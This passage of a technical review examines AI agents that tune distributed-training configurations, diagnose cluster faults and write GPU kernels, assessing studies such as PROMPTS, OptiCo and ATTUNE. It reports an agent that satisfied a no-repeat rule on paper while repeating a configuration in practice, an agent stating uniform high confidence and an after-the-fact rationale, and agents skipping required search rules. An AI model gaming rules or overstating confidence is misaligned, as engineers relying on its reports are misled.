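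ASAP's argument for the new mesh was that a higher data degree would give the chips more data to process in parallel. The batch had 256 texts of 8,192 tokens each, so it is easy to check how much data each group of eight tensor-parallel chips receives:

before: 256/8 texts × 8,192/8 tokens = 32,768 tokens

after: 256/16 texts × 8,192/4 tokens = 32,768 tokens

The amount does not change. A more likely explanation is that attention runs more efficiently when each group has a quarter of a text instead of an eighth, but Ding, Chen and colleagues do not report testing this. The same optimisation was in ASAP's database, so the agent may have found the answer there and added a reason.

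In the 256-chip job, the Analyzer first identified computation as the likely bottleneck, because communication took only 5.35% of the step. It then switched to communication because the five longest operations in its list were all exchanges between chips, although those five took only 0.05% of the time. The 5.35% covers only one type of exchange, so communication may still have been the bottleneck, but the evidence in the report does not establish this. The 2.58-fold throughput gain also includes the effect of a larger batch. In PROMPTS, where the batch size stays fixed, the same mesh change gives a 1.79-fold gain, which leaves a factor of about 1.44 for the larger batch.

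The explanations matter because an engineer will rely on them to choose between three proposals. When a user asked for its confidence level, ASAP gave roughly 85 to 90% in all three cases, although the evidence was much weaker in some than in others.

### PROMPTS and its eight jobs

PROMPTS divides the work the same way as ASAP. It has a larger collection of guides to particular models and chips, and it uses the TPU compiler to reject meshes that are invalid or need too much memory. Its eight jobs include ASAP's three, so only five are new. "Possible meshes" in the table is the size of the search space that Ding, Han and colleagues assume for a conventional search.

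| Job | Chips | Throughput gain | Possible meshes | Proposals that compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that scores answers | 512 | 41% | 55 | 3 of 3 |
| Fine-tuning, small model | 16 | 43% | 35 | 3 of 3 |
| Fine-tuning, medium model | 256 | 79% | 165 | 2 of 3 |
| Fine-tuning, moved from 256 chips | 128 | 14% | 45 | 1 of 3 |
| Model that scores answers, mixture of experts | 2,048 | 435% | 45 | 1 of 2 |
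| Serving Qwen 32B | 2 | 183% | 2 | 1 of 1 |
| Pre-training a DeepSeek model | 256 | 104% | 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Audio generation | 512 | 26% | 55 | 1 of 3 |

The proposals included the engineers' mesh every time. The median gain was 61%, and the average was 116%, raised a lot by the mixture-of-experts job. Ding, Han and colleagues count a job as a success only if every proposal compiles, and by that standard PROMPTS succeeded on three of the eight jobs. The compiler rejects bad proposals before they use any TPU time, so this is not a serious weakness in practice.

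The agent's first choice failed on the job that moved from 256 chips to 128. The job had run with degrees of 2 (data), 4 (tensor) and 32 (sequence), and the agent proposed 2, 4 and 16. With half the sequence degree, each chip had to hold activations for twice as much text, and the job ran out of memory. The engineers used the agent's second choice, 2, 2 and 32, which kept the texts in 32 pieces. The agent had listed the extra activation memory as a trade-off of its first choice but had not calculated whether it would fit. For the 512-chip job, it had claimed that a lower sequence degree would relieve memory, so its statements about memory were inconsistent between jobs.

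### How much does agreement with experts prove?

If PROMPTS had picked its meshes at random from the possible ones, the chance of including the engineers' choice all eight times would be about two in a billion. A fairer comparison would be with a simple rule, such as doubling one degree and halving another. For a mesh with three axes, this rule gives at most six new meshes, or neighbours. The engineers' solution was one of them for both the 512-chip model that scores answers and the 256-chip fine-tuning job, so three random neighbours would have included it half the time. For the move from 256 to 128 chips, there are only three ways to halve one degree, and PROMPTS proposed all three. The 16-chip job is stronger evidence because its solution is not a neighbour of the starting mesh.

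Ding, Han and colleagues also calculate that PROMPTS saves about 50 trial runs per job compared with black-box search, which tries configurations without using information about why they might be fast. PROMPTS needed 1.1 trials on average, and the average number of possible meshes is 51.4. The calculation therefore assumes that black-box search tries every mesh, but nobody ran that search. A search in random order would reach the engineers' mesh after about 26 trials on average, and one that uses earlier results to choose the next mesh might need fewer. The count of 165 possible meshes for the medium fine-tuning job also includes a fourth axis that every proposal left at 1. Without that axis, the count is 45.

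Trying every mesh would also have shown which one was fastest. Ding, Han and colleagues treat the engineers' configurations, which were found by manual analysis or automated search, as the right answers. For the DeepSeek job, which had nine possible meshes, trying them all would have taken only nine runs.

The test is also easier because all eight jobs came from engineers who had submitted an optimisation, so a better mesh always existed and the agent's task was always to propose one. The results do not show whether the agent would notice if the mesh was fine and something else was slowing the job down. Google has released neither the agents nor the confidential profiles, so outsiders cannot repeat the test or extend it to such jobs.

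The results support the more limited claim that, given a job with a poor mesh and the right documents, a 2025-era model could usually name, in under a minute, the change that a Google performance engineer would make. That is useful to a team without such an engineer.

### What happened without the documents

In a further test, Ding, Han and colleagues removed the documents on the Qwen 32B model and on its chip, the TPU7x. A senior performance engineer then annotated the agent's report. The agent had correctly found that a large copy operation was waiting for memory, running at 0.47% of its roofline. It suggested fusing the copy with a neighbouring computation to hide the delay. The engineer rejected this because the neighbouring computation also needed the memory, so fusing them would not help. The actual cause was a mismatch between the layouts of the operation's input and output, and aligning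 them would let the compiler remove the copy.

The agent also suggested removing an exchange that the model needed for its table of word representations. It missed a well-known pattern in which chips gather a whole array and then keep only a slice of it. A faster exchange can often replace this pattern, but the agent couldn't spot it because it looked at operations one at a time rather than in sequence.

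The agent's meshes were wrong because they were for four chips, and the user had asked for two. It apparently chose four because that was the usual number in its other documents. After the user repeated that it should be two and named a similar model that the agent knew, the agent proposed a valid mesh.

This is a single run, and Ding, Han and colleagues do not report a speed for its proposals. They also did not remove the profile, the database and the general guide one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes to the successes. A later tuning agent, ATTUNE, was tested without profiles.

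### A profile can point the wrong way

An agent that reads a profile correctly can still draw the wrong conclusion. For example, more overlap can go with slower steps. In the comparison behind this CCL-Bench finding, Ding, Oh and colleagues, an unrelated group at Cornell University, tested two ways to train a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model on eight GPUs. The job had more overlap with an expert degree of 4 than with a degree of 8, but its steps were slower.

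The eight GPUs hold one copy of each expert between them at an expert degree of 8, and two copies at a degree of 4. Keeping the copies identical means gathering more weights and averaging more gradients. Much of this extra traffic overlaps with computation, which raises the overlap figure, but the rest still lengthens the step, so an agent that aimed for high overlap would have chosen the slower job. Ding, Oh and colleagues found the cause by adding two measurements to the stored profiles: the communication time that did not overlap with anything, and the amount of data in each type of exchange.

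The simplest way to check a proposal is to run it. Ding, Oh and colleagues also built CCL-Search, an agent that proposes a configuration, runs it, reads the new profile and revises its proposal. They gave it 15 rounds to configure the training of Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, on 16 GPUs. It could change the degrees of tensor, data and pipeline parallelism, the micro-batch size and activation recomputation.

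| Training framework | Best degrees found (tensor, data, pipeline) | Step time |
|---|---|---|
| TorchTitan | 1, 4, 4 | 1.50 s |
| Megatron-LM | 4, 1, 4 | 0.44 s |
| Megatron-LM with TorchTitan's best settings | 1, 4, 4 | 1.3 s |

The step time fell by a factor of up to 8 in TorchTitan and 19 in Megatron-LM, but these speedups depend heavily on how bad the first configuration was. The last row of the table shows that the best settings found in one framework were about three times slower than necessary in the other, on the same chips and with the same model. General principles of sharding, such as those in ASAP's guide, would not reveal this difference, so an agent needs either documentation for the particular framework or measurements from it.

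### When the fault is in the cluster

Changing the mesh does not help if the job is slow because a machine is failing. Such faults are common in large runs. *CCL-D* (2026), which describes a tool for diagnosing them, reports that the training of Llama 3 405B on 16,000 GPUs had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Some faults make a job hang without an error message. PyTorch's standard watchdog takes 30 minutes to detect a hang, which wastes 8,000 GPU-hours on 16,000 GPUs, and it does not identify the cause.

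Conventional software can already find many of these faults. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a tool that works out which GPUs are waiting for which others and follows the chain to the source. The tool takes less than five seconds for a job on 32,000 GPUs. In an example from *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025), a program compared what the code was doing on every machine and isolated six machines that differed from the rest. The system automatically replaced them with spares, so the job could resume before anyone had explained the fault. It took several days of tests to establish that two of the six had defective GPUs.

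Slow machines are harder to find than stopped ones, because the symptoms often appear elsewhere. *ARGUS* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a tracing system that Tencent has run on more than 10,000 GPUs for over six months. In one job on about 4,000 GPUs, a single GPU took 173 milliseconds for each piece of the backward pass, while comparable GPUs took 92. The other stages of its pipeline had to wait for it, so their profiles showed idle gaps. All GPUs synchronised their gradients at the end of each step, so their total times were almost identical. None of the automatic alarms went off, and an engineer found the GPU by hand. An agent that saw only the profile of a waiting GPU might have blamed the pipeline and recommended fewer pipeline stages.

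In another job, on about 10,000 GPUs, steps slowed from the usual 30 seconds to more than 90. A monitoring system reported a broken network port, and the operators scheduled a network repair. But the traces showed that eight GPUs were taking 5.7 times as long as the others on an operation that involves no communication, so a network fault could not explain their slowness. Replacing the affected machines restored the speed.

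Zhou and colleagues find such causes with statistical tests and human engineers. They are also trying out language-model agents that start from the alarms, and say the agents cut average diagnosis time from tens of minutes to minutes. They give no figures on how often the agents are right.

In *Agentic Diagnosis for LLM Training at Scale*, Huang and Gu (2026) of the chipmaker AMD gave the commercial coding agents Claude Code and Cursor access to a training job's logs and to a database of measurements from its GPUs, network and processors. The agents follow written procedures that AMD's engineers maintain. They can read everything but cannot start or stop jobs, so a mistake cannot damage a running job.

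A user asked an agent why a training job on 192 GPUs was so slow. Its throughput had dropped by 20%, recovered, and dropped again by 23%. The agent found that each change coincided with a burst of repeated network transmissions on particular machines, while 20 of the 24 machines had none. The user restarted the job without the other four, and throughput rose 30%, from 2,520 to 3,287 tokens per second per GPU. This is better evidence than agreement with an expert, because the user acted on the diagnosis and the job returned to normal speed.

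In a second case, a job that had restarted from a saved state was only 1% slower than an identical one that had started afresh. Nearly all measurements were the same, but the slower job had about 35 active threads per machine instead of 18. The agent searched the source code and found that the restart created communication threads that never ended. Two patches, which also removed some unnecessary compilation, closed most of the gap.

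In a third case, the agent investigated a gradual slowdown. It ruled out the hardware and network and attributed the slowdown to the model, whose router had begun to send tokens to different experts. The timing fits this explanation, but nobody tested it by changing the router.

Huang and Gu present only successful diagnoses, so their article gives no success rate. They say that several cases took repeated analysis and correction, that simultaneous faults are harder, and that people should confirm important recommendations. AMD's engineers also added what they learned from these incidents to the procedures. Agents now have instructions for these kinds of fault, which is useful in practice but makes the cases a poor test of how agents handle new kinds.

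*DDBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a controlled test, though none of its cases is a training system. It consists of 60 past bugs in databases, messaging systems and other software that runs on several machines. As with a stalled training job, the agent must often work out how a problem in one process led to a symptom in another. It must also repair the code. Ten models attempted the 31 hardest bugs, first with only a description of the symptom and then with a short file of logs, traces or notes on the code as well.

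The extra information raised the average success rate from 31% to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest success rate without it (52%), and GPT 5.4 had the highest with it (68%). The gain was largest for bugs that depend on the timing of events, where the success rate rose from 30% to 75%, though there were only four such bugs. Across 310 pairs of attempts, the information turned 72 failures into successes and 13 successes into failures.

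Accurate information can mislead an agent when it describes something far from the fault. In one bug, a process that copied data to another machine was stuck, and the file correctly reported that disk use had grown past 512 MB. The database's log happened to have a default limit of 512 MB. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed the match and spent 45 of its 205 steps reading the storage code instead of fixing the stuck process.

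## Can agents tune a real training job unattended, and do they beat automatic search?

ASAP and PROMPTS propose a configuration and leave the trial run to an engineer. Newer agents launch the trials themselves, so they compete with conventional search software. Trials on a cluster are expensive. *AutoParallel* (Wang, Purandare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Hugging Face's sweep of 3,306 configurations cost about $469,000, and nearly half of those runs ran out of memory. A useful tuner therefore has to find a fast configuration with few trials or none.

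### What planners and black-box search can reach

A planner searches for a fast configuration by estimating how long each candidate would take. FlexFlow, the planner in *Beyond Data and Model Parallelism for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), proposes random changes to a layout, simulates them and uses the results to guide the next changes. It took 14 to 40 seconds to find layouts for four GPUs, compared with 12 to 27 hours for an earlier method based on reinforcement learning. Its layouts achieved up to 3.3 times the throughput of standard and expert-designed ones.

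*Alpa* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2022) divides the problem into two levels. For a given set of layers and GPUs, it lists the ways to split each operation and uses integer programming to pick the combination with the lowest estimated total time. It chooses all the splits together because the fastest split for one operation may leave its output in a layout that the next can't use until the GPUs exchange data. An outer search decides where to cut the model into pipeline stages and which GPUs each stage gets.

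On up to 64 GPUs, Alpa's plans for GPT-3 models matched Megatron-LM, a specialised training framework. Zheng and colleagues had tuned Megatron-LM's parallelism degrees with a grid search. On mixture-of-experts models, Alpa was 9.7 times as fast as the DeepSpeed framework on four nodes. DeepSpeed was an easy baseline to beat there because its implementation had no pipeline parallelism, which the slow links between nodes made essential. Alpa took 40 minutes to plan training for the largest GPT model.

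A planner can only optimise what its estimates cover. Alpa did not choose the number of micro-batches or the best way to overlap communication with computation, and it worked only if the size of every array was known in advance. Most planners also do not change kernels or communication libraries.

Black-box search runs each configuration instead of relying on estimates. Bayesian optimisation, the best-known kind, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next trial. It can tune any setting someone lists, but it learns only from the score. *Beyond the Trial-and-Error Loop* (Raina, Razaghi and colleagues, 2026) argues that Bayesian optimisation suits this problem badly. It works best when similar configurations have similar scores, but here a few extra bytes per activation value can decide whether a job runs at all. It also runs full trials of configurations that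 simple arithmetic would rule out.

### OptiCo: four agents and 11 settings

*OptiCo* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) divides the tuning among four agents built on GPT-5.2. One ranks the settings most likely to be limiting speed, one writes the next configuration, one launches it and one explains failures. The agents share a record of all past runs and can change 11 settings, including micro-batch size, the degrees of tensor, pipeline and expert parallelism, recomputation and overlap.

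Within 20 runs, OptiCo found configurations that beat those of human experts by only 1.84% on average. Chen and colleagues list 16 comparisons, covering eight models on 8 and 16 GPUs, with a median gain of about 1%. Only two gains exceed 3%, and ATTUNE, the agent described next, treats differences below 3% as noise. The experts had already tuned these jobs, so the 11 settings may have offered little further gain.

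OptiCo did better than Alpa and two other planners, AMP and Aceso, on a 7-billion-parameter model. AMP found no configuration that fitted in memory. A planner that underestimates memory use can fail to find a usable configuration, while an agent that runs its proposals can read the error and try again. This ability seems to matter a lot, since OptiCo reached only 79% of the experts' speed without the agent that explains failures, and 86% without the shared record.

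OptiCo is not allowed to repeat a configuration, but in one published trace the agent satisfied this rule while repeating one in practice. It turned recomputation off, which earlier runs had already tried, but left the number of recomputed layers at 2 so that the configuration would count as new. The agent noted that this number would no longer have any effect.

### How ATTUNE searches

ATTUNE is a tuning agent that Amazon uses for its own training jobs. As Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATTUNE*, describe it, a single coding agent can change any argument that the training framework exposes, apart from those known to alter what the model learns. It can also read the framework's source code to find out what an argument does. An engineer starts a campaign with one command, and the agent then repeats a loop:

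1. The agent states a hypothesis: which bottleneck a change should relieve, how, and by how much.
2. It changes one setting, or one group of parallelism degrees that have to change together.
3. A script copies the original job with only that change and launches a short run, 14 training steps in the main tests.
4. The agent diagnoses the result from the step time, memory use and log. If the bottleneck is still unclear, it profiles a run.
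5. The result goes into a ledger, which the agent consults before its next hypothesis.

The agent follows written instructions, called a skill, that include search rules and a catalogue of what each setting did in past campaigns. One rule is to retry any layout that runs out of memory, with memory-saving settings turned on, before rejecting it. Another is to retest earlier winning settings once the layout has stopped changing, because a setting that helps one layout may not help another.

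ATTUNE uses ordinary scripts to decide which results count, and the agent cannot overrule them. Every run uses the same model, text length, global batch size and numerical precision, and reads the same texts in the same order. These restrictions rule out some real speedups. *LIBRA* (2026), a search method without an agent, adjusts the batch size and parallelism during training and reached convergence in 31% less time on average than earlier methods, on up to 256 GPUs. ATTUNE keeps the batch size fixed because it measures only tokens per second, which isn't enough to judge a change in batch size.

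The scripts also allow for noise. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1%, the best of 20 equally fast recipes will look almost 2% faster than average by luck. A candidate therefore replaces the current best only if it is faster by more than 3% or three standard deviations, whichever is larger.

Each campaign has a budget in GPU-hours. In the main tests, this was 30 times what one short run of the original recipe used, and failed runs counted towards it. For MiniMax-M2 on 64 GPUs, the budget was 530 GPU-hours, or a little over eight hours on the whole cluster.

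### What the tuned recipes gained

Fan and colleagues tested ATTUNE on eight public recipes. The first four in the table are Nvidia's benchmark recipes, which they ran in Nvidia's software on the same type of GPU Nvidia had used. They moved the other four to Amazon's software and ran three campaigns on each, so the figures for those four are averages.

| Model | GPUs | Tokens/s per GPU before | After | Gain | MFU before and after |
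|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 H100 | 11,963 | 13,151 | 10% | 28%, 31% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 8 H100 | 12,970 | 15,223 | 17% | 30%, 35% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 8 H100 | 16,538 | 17,727 | 7% | 33%, 36% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64 H100 | 801 | 1,013 | 26% | 36%, 46% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 64 B200 | 895 | 2,365 | 164% | 3%, 9% |
| GLM-4.5 | 128 B200 | 724 | 969 | 34% | 7%, 10% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 128 B200 | 395 | 422 | 7% | 22%, 24% |
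| Mixtral-8x22B | 128 H100 | 1,072 | 1,072 | 0% | 26%, 26% |

The Nvidia results are impressive because Nvidia has a strong incentive to publish fast recipes for its own chips. The tuned versions also beat Nvidia's reported speeds by 6 to 17%. However, each model was tuned in only one campaign, its winning configuration was not measured again, and three of the four models had been used to develop ATTUNE or its catalogue.

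The gains in the other group depend mostly on how well the starting recipe suited the job, so a gain of 164% reflects the recipe as much as the agent. The MiniMax-M2 recipe came from a reinforcement-learning job on 128 GPUs and kept the optimiser's data in CPU memory. Fan and colleagues used it for ordinary fine-tuning on 64 B200s, which have 180 GB of memory each. All three campaigns moved the optimiser's data back to the GPUs and used more pipeline stages. The GLM-4.5 recipe was for H100s, which have less than half as much memory, so it also left room for improvement. The other two were vendors' benchmark recipes for the chips being tested, and ATTUNE improved them little or not at all.

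A gain of zero doesn't mean the job had reached its limit either. In Amazon's software, the Llama-3.1-405B and Mixtral recipes ran at only 58 to 60% of the speeds their vendors had published. About 30% of the extra time was spent on work the software does between steps, and the rest was inside the steps. ATTUNE can't fix this because it changes settings, not the framework's code. *PithTrain* (2026) presents a new training framework, and its results suggest how much the code can matter. With the same parallelism degrees on 32 H200 GPUs, GPT-OSS-120B trained at 209,000 tokens per second in Megatron-LM, 238,000 in TorchTitan and 312,000 in PithTrain.

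In a third test, on nine of Amazon's production jobs, ATTUNE's recipes were on average 1.7 times as fast per GPU as the ones Amazon's experts had tuned. The largest gain was 3.9 times, on a 397-billion-parameter Qwen model, where the whole job ran about twice as fast on half as many GPUs. That recipe also stopped offloading to the CPU and gave each GPU several separate groups of layers. OptiCo's 11 settings include neither of these changes nor the number of GPUs. But Amazon developed ATTUNE on the three models that these jobs train, so the results are better evidence that the tool is useful to Amazon than that it works on unfamiliar models.

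### The comparison at equal budgets

Fan and colleagues compared ATTUNE with other tuners by giving each the same GPU-hour budget and running three campaigns per model. OptiCo and ATTUNE both used the language model Claude Opus 4.8. One version of Bayesian optimisation first estimated each configuration's memory use and skipped those that would not fit.

| Tuner | MiniMax-M2: gain | GPU-hours used | GLM-4.5: gain | GPU-hours used |
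|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164% | 203 | 34% | 669 |
| OptiCo | 22% | 386 | 0% | 1,407 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 47% | 492 | 2% | 1,675 |
| Bayesian optimisation with memory check | 56% | 489 | 4% | 1,695 |
| Random search | 33% | 487 | 8% | 1,688 |

On MiniMax-M2, ATTUNE's worst campaign beat the best campaign of every other tuner. The result is less clear on GLM-4.5, where one random search campaign gained 23.4% and ATTUNE's worst gained 22.4%. Each tuner also had only three campaigns. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/20, or 0.05. ATTUNE reached that value in every comparison except the one with random search on GLM-4.5.

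OptiCo's deficit is partly due to the limited list of settings it can change. In one Bayesian campaign on MiniMax-M2, the winning recipe gained 51% over the original solely by keeping the optimiser's data on the GPUs, a change OptiCo could not make. On GLM-4.5, however, OptiCo never tried a layout that its settings allowed and that came within 2% of ATTUNE's best.

The black-box searches could choose every setting in the winning GLM-4.5 recipe, but they had too many combinations to try. The MiniMax-M2 list allows about three million, many of them impossible, and each campaign's budget covered only 23 to 38 launches. Two thirds of random search's launches on that model failed. The memory check cut the failure rate of Bayesian optimisation from 53% to 4%, but it didn't screen out slow configurations. On GLM-4.5, most of the configurations that passed the check were so slow that the search stopped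 them early.

A tuning campaign also has to save more than it costs. Fan and colleagues calculate the payback time as

days = GPU-hours spent / (GPUs × 24 × (1 − 1/(1 + gain)))

For MiniMax-M2, this is 203 / (64 × 24 × 0.62), or about 0.2 days of training. GLM-4.5 takes 0.9 days and Llama-3.1-405B takes 2. The formula leaves out the cost of the agent's language model, which was about $58 per campaign for MiniMax-M2 and $112 for GLM-4.5. It also assumes that the speedup lasts beyond the short test. The speedup did last when Fan and colleagues trained with one of the MiniMax-M2 recipes for 1,000 steps.

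Fan and colleagues built the system they tested, wrote the adapter that connected OptiCo to Amazon's software, and chose the settings for the black-box searches. They sensibly started all tuners from the same recipe, applied the same checks to each, and alternated between recipes in random order for the final measurements. But the comparison covers only two models, and one of them, GLM-4.5, belongs to the same family as a model used in ATTUNE's development. A test by another group on other models would be stronger evidence.

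### A change that mattered only later

The best GLM-4.5 campaign shows why tuning settings one at a time is hard. The original recipe used tensor parallelism of 2, pipeline parallelism of 8 and expert parallelism of 16, and it ran at 728 tokens per second per GPU. The agent launched nine search runs. It stopped some of them early and estimated their speeds itself.

| Launch | Tensor, pipeline, expert degrees | Other change | Tokens/s per GPU |
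|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 16, 8 | Fewer layers in the first and last stages | 708 |
| 2 | 1, 8, 16 | | Out of memory |
| 3 | 1, 16, 8 | | Out of memory |
| 4 | 1, 16, 8 | Full recomputation | 1,073 |
| 5 | 1, 8, 16 | Full recomputation | about 668 |
| 6 | 1, 16, 8 | As 4, with a different split of layers | about 1,083 |
| 7 | 1, 16, 8 | As 4, with another library for sending tokens to experts | about 1,022 |
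| 8 | 1, 16, 8 | As 4, with two groups of layers per GPU | 1,090 |
| 9 | 1, 16, 8 | As 4, with a context degree of 2 | about 602 |

With an expert degree of 16, tokens had to travel between nodes to reach their experts. The agent first reduced the degree to 8, which kept this traffic inside a node of eight GPUs. Speed barely changed, so the agent concluded that the placement of the experts made no difference. It suspected that other communication and the delay in launching many small kernels were limiting speed instead.

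Removing tensor parallelism would reduce both, but the job ran out of memory with 8 pipeline stages and again with 16. The agent then added full recomputation. It expected the extra computation to add little time, since the GPUs were often idle between kernels. The job now fitted in memory and ran 47% faster than the original.

The agent then went back to 8 stages and an expert degree of 16, and speed fell by about 38%. It concluded that the traffic between nodes now mattered because the rest of the step had become faster. As a simplified example, suppose the exchange between nodes takes 60 milliseconds and overlaps with 100 milliseconds of other work. Eliminating the exchange would save nothing. If the other work shrinks to 40 milliseconds, the step takes 60, and eliminating the exchange would save 20.

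The explanation is plausible, but launch 5 does not isolate it, because halving the number of pipeline stages also doubled the number of GPUs that had to average their gradients, from 8 to 16. The agent mentioned this as a possible cause. The launch does show that the earlier conclusion about expert placement held only for the earlier layout. Fan and colleagues measured the final recipe, from launch 8, again and found it 55% faster than the original.

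### Does the agent need to diagnose anything?

Fan and colleagues removed parts of ATTUNE one at a time and ran five campaigns with each version on two smaller models, using eight H200 GPUs. The table gives the average gain over the public recipe.

| Version | GLM-4.7-Flash | Nemotron-3-Nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full ATTUNE | 88% | 49% |
| Without the skill | 67% | 43% |
| Only OptiCo's 11 settings | 18% | 49% |
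| Without logs and profiles | 73% | 48% |

Limiting the agent to 11 settings hurt results the most, but only on GLM-4.7-Flash, where the biggest gain again came from moving the optimiser's data back to the GPUs. On Nemotron-3-Nano, those 11 settings already included the best changes. Without the skill, the agent still found large gains, but half of its launches failed.

The version without logs and profiles received only each run's score and whether it had succeeded. Its average gain was lower on both models, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.24 and 0.14). So on these jobs an agent could get most of the benefit without data on where the time went, by trying changes that usually help and keeping the ones that worked. Budanaz and colleagues similarly found that profiling tools saved tokens without making kernels measurably faster.

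Diagnosis may still help. On GLM-4.7-Flash the difference was 15 percentage points, and the campaigns without logs varied so much that five were too few to tell whether it was real. Both jobs also ran on a single node, so they avoided the slow links that complicated the GLM-4.5 campaign. An agent also still has to diagnose faults such as a failing machine. But a large speedup is weak evidence that an agent has understood a bottleneck, even if it states a convincing hypothesis before every launch.

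### Wrong lessons and skipped rules

ATTUNE's agents write down what they learn so that later campaigns can use it. After the main tests, Fan and colleagues compared 155 of these lessons with the records of the campaigns that produced them. They judged 71 correct and general, rewrote 34, and found 31, a fifth, to be wrong. Of the remaining 19, 11 had no supporting evidence and 8 rested on a single model or campaign.

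A wrong catalogue entry about turning tensor parallelism off misled the agent in one of the GLM-4.5 campaigns, which never reached the winning layout. In the best campaign, the agent concluded that expert placement didn't matter, and this could easily have become another wrong lesson if the agent had stopped after its first launch. People now review each lesson before it enters the catalogue.

Correct lessons can also be useless if the model would give the same answers without them, so a catalogue is most valuable where it corrects the model's answers. Fan and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5 without the skill on 106 entries in the reviewed catalogue. Its answers fully matched 19 entries, partly matched 59 and contradicted 27. For example, it predicted that settings that fuse or overlap operations would add up to a large gain, but in Amazon's campaigns they made no difference or slowed the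 job down.

The agents did not always follow the search rules either. The agents in all three GLM-4.5 campaigns were told to retry a layout with memory-saving settings if it ran out of memory, but only those in the best campaign did so for the layout that won. That campaign gained 55%, and the others gained 22% and 25%. Fan and colleagues conclude that the harness should enforce the most important rules, as it already enforces the budget.

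### Expert-level plans without an agent

Planners have also improved since Alpa. AutoParallel, which Wang and colleagues developed at Meta, takes an ordinary PyTorch model and a mesh of GPUs and decides how to split each operation. It uses no language model. For every operation, it lists the splits that give the correct result, then looks for the combination that minimises

total cost = computation time of all operations + time to convert data between their layouts

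It estimates computation time as the roofline plus a minimum launch time per kernel. Its estimate of communication time accounts for the network speed along each mesh axis and the method that Nvidia's communication library would choose. To check the estimates, Wang and colleagues ran 11 plans for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same 32 GPUs. Step times ranged from 365 to 790 milliseconds, and the plan with the lowest estimated time was the fastest.

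AutoParallel was faster than expert-written recipes on nine of 14 combinations of model and mesh, which ranged from 8 to 128 GPUs. It was up to 18.3% faster on those nine and at most 3.6% slower on the other five. Planning for an 8-billion-parameter model took 25 seconds to 4 minutes, depending on the mesh, and used no trial runs.

Some of AutoParallel's plans differ from what engineers usually write. After attention, tensor parallelism normally has p GPUs combine partial results, with each GPU sending about (p − 1)/p of the data. AutoParallel instead rearranged the data before the next multiplication, so each GPU sent only (p − 1)/p² of it. With p = 8, that is an eighth as much. The GPUs must collect more weights, but they can do this while computing.

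The plans may not have caused all of the gains, because AutoParallel's programs were also compiled differently from the experts'. For the MuseGlimmer model, AutoParallel chose the same plan as the experts, yet throughput differed by up to 3.4%, so differences of that size may be unrelated to planning.

Fast planning is especially useful when a job changes. Wang and colleagues made a plan for texts of 2,048 tokens and then reused it for longer ones. A fresh plan was 42% faster than the reused one at 8,192 tokens and 51% faster at 32,768. An agent that needs hundreds of GPU-hours per campaign can't adapt to each new job with so little compute.

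AutoParallel and ATTUNE solve different parts of the problem, and neither paper compares the two. AutoParallel needs the user to supply the mesh shape, does not handle pipeline parallelism, and leaves engineers to write the code that routes tokens to experts. Much of ATTUNE's gain came from pipeline stages, offloading and the libraries that carry tokens to experts. But ATTUNE can only use splits that the framework's arguments allow, so it could not produce AutoParallel's mixed layouts. An engineer could use a planner to choose the splits and an agent for the rest.

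Raina and colleagues, at AMD, combined the two approaches. Their system times a few layers on a single node and calculates how much time the rest of the cluster would add. In each of three tests with seven to nine configurations, the configuration projected to be fastest was also the fastest in practice. An agent uses these projections to search for fast configurations instead of launching full jobs. On Mixtral-8x22B, its best recipe ran 27% faster in measurements than AMD's published one, but it used 8-bit arithmetic where AMD's used 16-bit, a change that ATTUNE would not allow.

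They also varied the search method and the source of the scores separately:

| Search method | Source of scores | Best projected tokens/s per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's agent | Timed layers | 4,698 |
| Claude Code | Timed layers | 4,275 |
| All of 530 configurations | Simulation only | 3,656 |
| AMD's agent | Simulation only | 3,445 |

With simulated scores, trying every configuration gave a better result than the agent. Scoring with timed layers instead raised the agent's result by 36%, and Raina and colleagues attribute its advantage over exhaustive search to these better scores rather than to how it searched. The figures are projections, so part of the 36% may come from the difference between the two scoring methods. The table doesn't include an exhaustive search with timed layers. At the reported rate of roughly 25 GPU-minutes per trial, testing all 530 configurations would take about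 220 GPU-hours, close to what ATTUNE used for one MiniMax-M2 campaign. That run would show whether the agent finds better recipes than exhaustive search or only needs fewer trials.

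## How well do agents write the low-level code that runs on GPUs and TPUs?

By late 2026, the best agents could write kernels that ran faster than many written by human experts. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system whose kernels were on average 4.40 times as fast as Nvidia's optimised PyTorch baseline on 209 public tasks. But *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six agents on operations from Alibaba's servers, and the best reached only 10.7% of the speed the hardware allows. None beat the kernels already in use. The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests used different scoring, chips, programming languages and models.

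### What makes a kernel fast

A fast kernel moves little data, combines operations that would otherwise each read and write the same numbers, and does its arithmetic on the chip's matrix units. For example, the plain method of computing attention on a text of 8,192 tokens, with 128 numbers per token, scores every pair of tokens, converts the scores to weights, and uses the weights to average the tokens' values. There are 67 million scores, which take up 134 MB at 2 bytes each. If each of the three steps is a separate kernel, the chip has to write both the scores and the weights to memory and read them back. Moving that data takes at least 160 microseconds on an H100, while the two matrix products take only 35 at the chip's peak rate.

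A fused kernel works through the scores in small tiles that fit in the fast memory beside the processing units. It keeps running totals instead of storing all the scores, so it moves only the inputs and the output, about 8 MB, which takes about 3 microseconds. Arithmetic now limits the speed, so it matters which units do it. An H100's ordinary arithmetic units perform about 67 trillion operations per second, so they would take more than 500 microseconds to compute the same products, instead of 35.

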